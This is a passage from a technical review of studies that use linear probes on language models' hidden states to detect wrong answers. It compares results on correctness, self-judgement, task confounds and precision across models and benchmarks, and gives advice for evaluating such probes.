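| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths to films | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.721 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films to maths | 0.781 | 0.215 | 0.788 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Maths to films | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.874 |
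| OLMo-3-7B | Films to maths | 0.776 | 0.441 | 0.686 |

The judgement direction transferred above chance in all eight cases (0.572 to 0.928). The correctness direction scored below chance in all eight (0.167 to 0.441), and its confidence interval included 0.5 only for OLMo's transfer from films to mathematics.

The last column matters most for the rest of the literature, because that probe is of a standard kind and was trained without any information about the model's judgement. In every transfer, it still ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that the model rejected, even where correctness and endorsement were only loosely related in the training data. In the mathematics sample, for example, Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 93% of its right answers but also 75% of its wrong ones.

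The difference between the judgement and correctness directions remained after Lu adjusted for the answer's probability and length, and it didn't appear with shuffled training labels or random directions. The pattern also appeared on MMLU and TruthfulQA, where Lu inserted the letter of a candidate answer and asked the model to judge it. Across 16 transfers, the judgement direction scored 0.544 to 0.823 and the correctness direction 0.206 to 0.487. To check that the directions weren't just detecting a tendency to say "Yes", Lu repeated these tests with the letters X and Y as the verdicts, swapping their meanings between two prompts. The judgement direction still did better in all 16, although two of the models rejected very few correct answers on MMLU.

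### What a score below chance means

On conflict cases, as in Jayabahu's conversations with rivals, the labels for correctness and judgement are opposite, so any direction's AUROCs for the two add up to 1. A direction that scores 0.167 for correctness therefore scores 0.833 for judgement. Lu's correctness direction was tracking the model's judgement, although Lu had constructed it to cancel that judgement out.

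In the example with axes at right angles, this couldn't happen. The correctness direction would be (2, 0), which scores B above C. If the axes instead meet at an angle θ, the gap along the correctness direction is

score(C) − score(B) = 4αβ cos θ − 4α²,

which is positive when cos θ is greater than α/β. With strengths of 1 and 2, the angle has to be less than 60 degrees. So a reversed score within one kind of question suggests that the directions for correctness and judgement overlap. Lu did find reversed scores there, in seven of the eight combinations of model and question type.

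One plausible reason for the overlap is that a yes-or-no label is too coarse. Suppose the only relevant quantity in the hidden states is how strongly the model endorses an answer, and that it averages 2 for A, 1 for C, −1 for B and −2 for D. Within each verdict, the model endorses right answers slightly more strongly than wrong ones. The judgement direction is then 3 and the correctness direction is 1. Both point the same way and rank C above B, even though the model has no separate representation of correctness.

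The transfer results fit this explanation quite well. If the two directions gave the same ranking, their AUROCs in each row of the table would add up to 1, and in seven of the eight rows the sum is between 0.99 and 1.10. Lu also compared answers to the same question across all four cells. In every transfer, the correctness direction responded more to judgement than to correctness. In six of the eight, the judgement direction responded more to correctness than the correctness direction did.

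However, a single quantity doesn't explain all the results. When Lu fitted and tested the directions on the same kind of question, the two AUROCs added up to between 1.11 and 1.35. For Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, the correctness direction scored 0.693, clearly above chance. The hidden states may therefore contain some information about correctness that is specific to mathematics or films and doesn't transfer to other kinds of question. This would fit Azizian and colleagues' claim that each task has its own direction.

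Scores below chance can also have causes unrelated to the model's judgement. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on only the wording of Marks and Tegmark's city statements and tested them on the negated versions. One was 35% accurate, because it had memorised pairs of cities and countries whose labels reverse when "not" is added. Shared wording can't easily explain Lu's results, since mathematics problems and questions about actors have little wording in common.

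### Selected cases and unreliable verdicts

Lu's sample doesn't show how often correctness and judgement conflict in ordinary use. Between 25% and 45% of the retained answers were conflict cases, but half of the retained answers were wrong by design, and the sample kept only 3% to 43% of the original questions. If conflicts are rare, a probe that reads judgement can still detect errors well, as the AUROC of 0.90 in the opening example shows.

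The selection also leaves out errors that a model repeats in all eight attempts, since every retained question has at least one right answer among the eight. Lu's test therefore can't show how a probe would score them.

The models often misjudged their own answers. Llama-3.1-8B rejected two thirds of its right answers about films, and Qwen2.5-14B rejected 72%. Lu may therefore have partly measured caution about a kind of question rather than judgement of the particular answer. In an earlier paper, *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025), Lu and two colleagues found an even broader signal, a single axis that encoded both assent to factual claims and judgements of what is good.

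### Evidence from larger models and other probes

None of Lu's models had more than 14 billion parameters, and a larger model might separate correctness from its own judgement more clearly. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives related evidence from Gemma 4 31B. The model answered multiple-choice questions and later decided whether to show its answer to a user or say "I don't know". A probe on the hidden state just after the answer, before any mention of this choice, predicted the decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only about 0.66. Gemma 3 27B showed the same imbalance.

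These were trained logistic-regression probes, so the weak correctness signal isn't specific to difference-of-means probes. But Kumaran also found that the directions for correctness and for the decision were roughly at right angles, which fits poorly with the idea that both reflect one underlying quantity. Deciding to show an answer isn't quite the same as judging it correct, and the larger models may organise this information differently.

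Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, make a stronger case for a separate signal. They had models answer each question 50 times and trained a linear probe to predict the share of right answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80, and the probe's direction had a cosine below 0.04 with the direction for the model's stated confidence. However, Ying and colleagues' objection to the ordinary cosine also applies to this result. The probe also read hidden states from the end of the prompt, so it could only predict how often the model would answer a question correctly. Lu's comparison of a right and a wrong answer to the same question is a harder test.

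Gekhman and colleagues found that their probe ranked several answers to one question better than the model's own estimates of the probability that each was correct. The probe therefore wasn't merely copying the model's stated verdict, but it may still have been reading the model's judgement rather than the truth, if that judgement is more finely graded than the yes-or-no reply conveys.

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tried another way to separate truth from the model's attitude to its answer, by training a probe to predict whether a model's first answer was correct and then keeping the probe fixed while a user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose when the model switched to the correct answer, as it should. But it also rose on 79 of 80 questions when the user just asked again and the model repeated a wrong answer. The probe seemed to follow whether the model was sticking to an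 answer. Results from Llama-3-8B partly supported this, but on four other models the pattern didn't hold for questions outside the probe's training data, so it may be specific to a few models.

### A test for endorsed answers

Lu used only difference-of-means probes, which other features can easily distort. In the example with perpendicular axes, a logistic regression trained on equal numbers of all four kinds of answer could ignore the judgement axis and classify every average correctly. Lu's results therefore show what one common type of probe tracks, but other types might behave differently.

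A better test would train a new probe to separate right answers from wrong ones using only answers the model endorsed, with the two groups matched by how confidently the model endorsed them. Success on held-out questions would show that the hidden states contain information about correctness beyond the verdict. Users would want this information from a probe, since they can get the verdict by asking the model. Training the probe on the conflict cases alone wouldn't help, because it could score perfectly by predicting the opposite of the verdict.

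### Features for uncertainty and features for errors

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, built a similar two-by-two table with confidence in place of self-judgement. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B multiple-choice questions from MMLU and measured how widely each model spread its probability over the four options. They counted the quarter of questions with the least spread as confident and the quarter with the most as uncertain.

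They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that differed between the groups. They classed a feature as an uncertainty feature if it was more active for uncertain right answers than for confident right answers, and as an incorrectness feature if it was more active for confident wrong answers than for confident right ones. They called features that met both conditions "confounded". Llama had 700 pure uncertainty features, 255 pure incorrectness features and 102 confounded ones.

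When Patel and colleagues switched features off, the effects differed greatly between the groups. Switching off a single uncertainty feature lowered Llama's accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, while switching off an incorrectness feature lowered it by only 0.03 points on average. Switching off 55 of the confounded features together raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and made the model much more confident.

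The incorrectness features also barely predicted errors, with AUROCs close to chance. Three confounded features from one layer, which tracked uncertainty as well as errors, reached 0.787, slightly below the 0.805 for the spread of the model's output probabilities. The poor performance of features specific to confident errors favours the recall view over the general view.

The pure incorrectness category is rather fragile, though. When Patel and colleagues split the questions at the median instead of comparing the extreme quarters, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features kept their label, compared with 90% of the confounded ones. They also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the 255 are probably due to chance.

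Looking at features one by one could also miss a signal spread over many of them. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that in GPT-2, a small model, each single feature explained less than 6% of the variation in correctness, while linear probes explained more than 35%. A weak result for individual features therefore doesn't show that a probe on the whole hidden state would fail.

### A model's own states and another model's

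If a probe only detects how difficult a question is, it shouldn't matter much which model's hidden states it uses. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether one model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's hidden states or another's. The main experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. All the probes used hidden states from the end of the question, before the model had written an answer.

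On the full test sets, a model's own states gave no reliable advantage. But the models matched in whether they answered correctly on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a probe that detects whether Llama will succeed can also predict Qwen's success fairly well. To remove the effect of this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

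On these questions, probes on a model's own states did better than the best rival probe for all three models and all three factual datasets, but they closed only about 5% of the gap between that rival and a perfect AUROC. In a version of the test that added the larger Qwen-3-32B as a rival, the advantage for the three original models was 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers. The figures imply that the probes on a model's own states scored only about 0.50 to 0.57. On mathematics, a model's own states had no consistent advantage.

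How the questions were selected makes the size of the advantage hard to interpret. Whenever the target model is right on these questions, the other model is wrong, so any information in the other model's states about its own success can mislead the probe that uses them. This may account for part of the advantage. But if hidden states reflected only the difficulty of the question, neither probe would have had an advantage, so the result is still evidence that the states contain something specific to the model.

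On factual questions, the advantage probably comes from recall. It was near zero in the early layers and began to grow about a quarter of the way through the models, a pattern that Ashuach and colleagues connect with the retrieval of stored facts. They also replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns and trained new probes on the resulting hidden states. For the factual datasets, these probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' performance above chance. Much of the signal therefore came from familiarity with the things mentioned. These results can't show whether a model also represents a particular answer as wrong, because the hidden states came from before the model answered.

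## How far a probe can be relied on to catch errors

A user who wants to catch errors may not care whether a probe detects truth, recall or the model's own judgement, as long as it flags wrong answers and leaves right ones alone. Published results on how well probes do this vary widely, with AUROCs in recent studies ranging from above 0.95 to almost exactly 0.5. Two studies got about 0.95 and 0.65 with the same model and the same questions. Much of the variation comes from how researchers built their tests.

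### The strongest results for probes

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) used probes to flag invented entities, such as names, in long answers. On Llama-3.3-70B, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.71 for semantic entropy, which requires several sampled answers. Models asked to identify their own hallucinations scored only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. An invented name often means the model had little information about the subject, and probes detect errors of that kind most easily. The probes may therefore score below 0.90 on mistakes about well-known people.

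Lee and colleagues got their average of 0.952 on paired examples, in which each question or dialogue comes with right and wrong responses that the model reads rather than writes. A small neural network did no better than logistic regression. Scores rose with model size, and on TruthfulQA they went from 0.865 for a model with half a billion parameters to 0.979 for Llama-3.1-70B.

But in a small pilot, the paired-example direction failed on the model's own answers. Lee and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer TruthfulQA's 817 questions, and it got 447 right. The difference-of-means direction from the paired examples scored 0.477 on these answers, which is indistinguishable from guessing with a sample of this size. It was almost at right angles to the direction for the model's own answers (cosine −0.095). Lee and colleagues compare this score with the 0.943 that a full probe scored on paired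 examples, but a fairer comparison is about 0.82, the score of the difference-of-means direction alone in the base version of the model. They give no score for a probe trained on the model's own answers, so the pilot shows that the paired-example direction doesn't transfer to those answers, but it doesn't show that the model lacks information about whether they are correct.

Transfer between the paired datasets was weak too. In Mistral-7B, probes trained on one dataset and adapted with 500 examples from another averaged 0.703 on the second, compared with 0.931 for probes trained on the second from the start. Lee and colleagues suggest that each dataset contains a different type of hallucination. To support this, they split TruthfulQA in half by topic and found that the directions for the two halves had a cosine of 0.85, compared with about 0.12 between datasets. However, the two halves also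 share a format and writing style, and a probe that had learned the style would produce the same pattern.

### Answers that the model wrote itself

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, moved from artificial falsehoods to a model's own mistakes. They first repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and got almost the same result, 83% accuracy at the best layer of Llama 2 7B. They then replaced the random falsehoods with plausible ones, accepting a false sentence only if the model's perplexity on it was less than 10% above its perplexity on the true one. Accuracy fell to 74% for probes trained on the original sentences and 77% for probes trained on the new ones.

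Finally, they asked the model TriviaQA questions ten times each and kept the ones it answered correctly about half the time. They trained new probes on these answers and tested them on questions from a quiz website that was left out of the training data. Average accuracy was only 56% to 59% for Llama 2, depending on the layer, and 56% to 58% for OPT-6.7b, and choosing a better threshold didn't improve it.

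The probes had trained on the same kind of answers, so a failure to transfer does not fully explain their poor performance. The choice of questions probably explains part of it. Each question contributed about as many right answers as wrong ones, so a probe gained nothing from recognising hard questions or obscure subjects. The result therefore better reflects what the probes could detect about the answers themselves. It may still understate how well probes can work in general, since both models are old and the probes read only the last token. Gekhman and colleagues' probes ranked answers to the same question much better in newer models.

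Training on artificial errors seems to be a poor substitute for training on real ones. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues trained probes on three tasks that require a model to stick to supplied material. The probes were reliable on data like their training data, reaching 95% of their best performance as early as layer 4. They did poorly on other tasks, and probes trained on errors that people had edited into the text did poorly on the model's own errors.

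### When the type of task predicts the error

Even a test on model-written text can be misleading if the errors are concentrated in one part of the dataset. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in RAGTruth, a dataset of 17,790 responses from six models. The models answered questions from supplied passages, summarised news, or described a business from structured data. Human annotators marked any content that the supplied material didn't support, so the labels record support rather than truth.

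Llama-2-7B put unsupported content in 86% of its business descriptions, 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flags every business description and nothing else therefore has an AUROC of 0.71 on the whole test set. ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses model internals, scored 0.73 to 0.75, and a probe of Azaria and Mitchell's type scored 0.70. Within each task, ReDeEP scored 0.64 on answers, 0.58 on summaries and only 0.40 on business descriptions. Dubanowska and colleagues also found that a linear probe could perfectly identify the business task from the hidden states, so a detector trained on the whole dataset could easily learn to recognise the task instead of the errors.

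With Llama-2-7B, the five detection methods tuned or trained on RAGTruth scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on answers to questions from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. A linear probe trained on SQuAD reached 0.69, so the hidden states contained some usable information.

The results for the linear probes probably overstate the failure. Several reported AUROCs are exactly 0.5 where the detector flagged every response, and the linear probes' AUROCs usually match the average of their accuracy on right responses and their accuracy on wrong ones. This suggests that Dubanowska and colleagues computed some AUROCs from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. A probe whose scores all fall on one side of the threshold then gets 0.5, however well it ranks the responses. The figures for ReDeEP (0.52) and the Azaria and Mitchell probe (0.55) don't have this pattern, so those two apparently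 did fail to rank the new answers.

### A larger comparison

Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared 22 detection methods on six datasets in *PARALLAX* (2026). They ran all 22 only on Llama-3.3-70B, and tested a few on eleven other models with two datasets. They argue that four of the six datasets place a right and a wrong answer in the prompt, so a detector can succeed by comparing texts. As a control, they scored each answer by how closely its words match the reference answer, using nothing from inside the model. The table gives some AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

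| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the reference answer | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Probe on changes between layers (DRIFT) | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Probe on the last token at one layer | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

On HaluEval, word overlap alone did slightly better than DRIFT, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe. When they tested DRIFT on freely written responses instead, its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

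The control's score of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the control uses the reference answer, which a deployed detector wouldn't have. If the right answer in the dataset is the reference answer, word overlap will identify it however it is phrased, so the score doesn't show that right answers can be identified from their wording alone. A better control would be a classifier given only the question and answer. The drop to 0.62 is more convincing, although it may partly be because a model's own errors are harder to detect than planted ones.

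HaluBench gave the most encouraging results. Across twelve models, DRIFT and the last-token probe each averaged 0.879, compared with 0.557 for agreement between sampled answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu present HaluBench and RAGTruth as tests on text the model itself wrote. But RAGTruth's expert labels are for responses from six older models, which don't include Llama-3.3-70B, so the probes were apparently tested on another model's text. The same is probably true of HaluBench, whose labels also came from outside the study. If so, the 0.879 measures how well a model's hidden states reflect errors in text it reads, and is weak evidence of how well they reflect its own mistakes.

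### Why results on RAGTruth differ so much

Hussain and Kantarcioglu call RAGTruth an unsolved benchmark and write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, but their own results include one method that scored 0.39 and another that scored 0.78. The higher-scoring method is a probe that measures how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled answers. It may be detecting the type of task, since some tasks leave a model more freedom in how it answers than others.

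Later in 2026, *Grounding Probes* reported AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on RAGTruth. The method has a separate model read the finished response, averages that model's hidden states over it, and applies logistic regression. The main difference is probably the amount of training data. The probes in *Grounding Probes* were trained on 15,090 responses. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had 500 for training and testing together, although DRIFT takes 49,164 numbers as input. Even with 15,090 responses, a probe using all the dimensions and the default penalty on large weights fitted its training data almost perfectly and scored 0.03 to 0.10 lower on the test data than a simpler version. The near-chance results in *PARALLAX* are therefore poor evidence that the information is missing.

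The higher figures partly reflect differences between tasks, as Dubanowska and colleagues warned. The best probe's AUROC falls from 0.894 when the three tasks are pooled to 0.859 when it is averaged over them, which is still far above chance. Without further training, the *Grounding Probes* detectors scored 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's questions, 0.68 to 0.80 on its dialogues and 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries. The summary results were weak even though summarisation was one of the three tasks in the training data.

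### Whether the paired-example results survive

Two of Lee and colleagues' three datasets, TruthfulQA and the dialogue part of HaluEval, belong to the collections that Hussain and Kantarcioglu criticise. Both studies used TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Lee and colleagues report 0.953, while the probes in *PARALLAX* scored between 0.63 and 0.66.

Both groups used answers supplied with the dataset, but Lee and colleagues had 4,135, about five per question, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu had 1,634, two per question. More training data would raise a probe's score, and so would overlap between the training and test sets. TruthfulQA often lists several versions of the same misconception, and if different versions ended up in both sets, a probe could classify a false answer correctly because it had been trained on a paraphrase. Lee and colleagues balanced their splits by label, which doesn't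 by itself prevent this, but keeping all the answers to a question in the same set would.

The only control for the text is its length, which scored 0.51 to 0.61. Length can't explain a score of 0.95, but wording might. Correct answers to TruthfulQA often deny that something happens, so a classifier could score well just by detecting denials. Until someone runs a proper text-only classifier on the same splits, the paired-example results are evidence only that probes can sort a fixed collection of answers. Given the 0.477 in the pilot, they provide little reason to expect the same probes to catch a model's own errors.

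### How the mix of errors changes the score

A probe's overall AUROC also depends on the mix of errors, because it is an average of the scores for each kind of error, weighted by how common each kind is. Cheang and colleagues' last-token scores for LLaMA-3-8B were 0.69 on associated hallucinations and 0.93 on unassociated ones. In their full dataset, 16% of the errors were associated, which gives an overall AUROC of 0.89. Among errors about the most popular subjects, 29% were associated, which gives 0.86. If 80% were associated, the overall AUROC would be 0.74.

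These figures are only illustrative, because the two values come from separately trained probes. A single probe would have to handle both kinds of error and might do worse on one or both. The calculation also assumes that correct answers keep the same scores, which may not hold when the questions change.

Improving a model can leave a larger share of errors that are hard for a probe to catch. After refusal training, Cheang and colleagues found refusal rates of 82% for unassociated hallucinations and 28% for associated ones. Applied to the full dataset, these rates would leave far fewer errors, but they would raise the associated share of those errors from 16% to about 43% and lower the probe's illustrative AUROC to 0.83.

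### How many flags are right

AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, but the usefulness of a flag does. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a probe flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones. It flags 80 errors and 90 correct answers, so its precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, is 80/170, or 47%.

| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Errors caught | Correct answers flagged | Precision |
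|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 280 | 65 (10%) | 81% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 (10%) | 47% |
| 100 | 80 | 180 (20%) | 31% |
| 20 | 16 | 98 (10%) | 14% |

If the questions change and the probe starts flagging 20% of the correct answers, precision falls to 31%, even though the probe still catches 80 of the 100 errors. Users might not notice the cause, since they see only that more of the flags are wrong.

Whether a precision of 47% is good enough depends on what happens to flagged answers. A person who reviews the 170 flagged answers finds 80 errors, compared with about 17 in a random selection of the same size, and only 20 errors remain among the other 830 answers. The probe is therefore quite useful for choosing which answers to review. Wang's figures on financial questions also showed a gain over random review, though a smaller one. Blocking every flagged answer would remove more correct answers (90)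 than wrong ones (80), so it is worthwhile only if showing an error does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as withholding a correct answer. At a precision of 31%, that threshold rises to 2.25 times.

Precision also differs between kinds of error. At the rates Cheang and colleagues found with a threshold of 0.5, precision would be 56% if 100 of 1,000 answers were unassociated hallucinations, but 17% if those 100 were associated hallucinations. The second figure is lower mostly because the probe wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers in the test with associated hallucinations.

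*Grounding Probes* reports a similar decline. About 35% of the responses in its test set contained unsupported content, and the best probe had an F1 score of 0.763 at a threshold of 0.5. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of errors caught.) On responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, about 10% of which contained errors, F1 fell to about 0.40. F1 would have fallen just because errors were rarer, but the probe was also worse at ranking these responses, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.82. The drop matters because a user is more likely to deploy a model wrong 10% of the time than one wrong 35% of the time.

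### Which models the evidence covers

Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Servedio and colleagues used two models from 2022 and 2023, and Dubanowska and colleagues applied linear probes to models with at most 8 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, from Llama 2 to Qwen3. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, including two versions of DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before answering.

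Larger models did better on TruthfulQA in both of the broader studies. But on HaluBench, size made little difference, and Gemma-3-12b scored slightly higher than the 70B and 72B models with the last-token probe. Both datasets mainly test how a model processes answers written by others, so they can't show whether a larger model's own mistakes are easier or harder to detect.

Probe studies largely leave out the strongest commercial models, since only their developers can read the hidden states. An outside user can still apply the *Grounding Probes* method to these models' responses, because it uses another model's hidden states. But that other model processes only the finished text, so the method can't detect signs of uncertainty or recall inside the model that wrote it.

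### What to check before relying on a probe

A developer who offers a probe should report its results on whole datasets left out of training, using answers from the model that users will run. The technical settings also have to match those used to train the probe. In *Grounding Probes*, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16 when the model accidentally ran at a different numerical precision.

Evaluations should report results separately for each task and each kind of error, with at least one figure for errors about well-known subjects, so that users can weight the figures by the errors they expect. Dubanowska and colleagues also recommend comparing any detector with a rule that uses only the type of task, and testing whether the detector can locate the wrong part of an answer, which would make flagged answers much quicker to review.

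The probe should beat a detector that reads only the text. On RAGTruth, the text-based detector LettuceDetect had an AUROC of 0.864, against 0.894 for the best probe in *Grounding Probes*. At a threshold of 0.5, LettuceDetect had the better F1 score, 0.792 against 0.763. Averaging the two detectors' scores raised the AUROC to 0.924, so the probe was most useful when combined with the text-based detector. A second control is a probe on a copy of the model with random weights, which reached 0.625 in Wang's pilot.

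The threshold needs its own test on new data, and small samples aren't enough. If a probe wrongly flags 10% of correct answers, a test on 100 correct answers estimates this rate only to within about 6 percentage points, and a test on 400 to within about 3. Users also need to check a random sample of the answers the probe didn't flag, because checking only the flagged ones reveals false alarms but not missed errors.

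Catching confident errors requires checking answers against an outside source, such as a database, a document or a person who knows the subject. A low error score from the probe does not justify skipping this check when a mistake would be serious, particularly for questions about familiar subjects.
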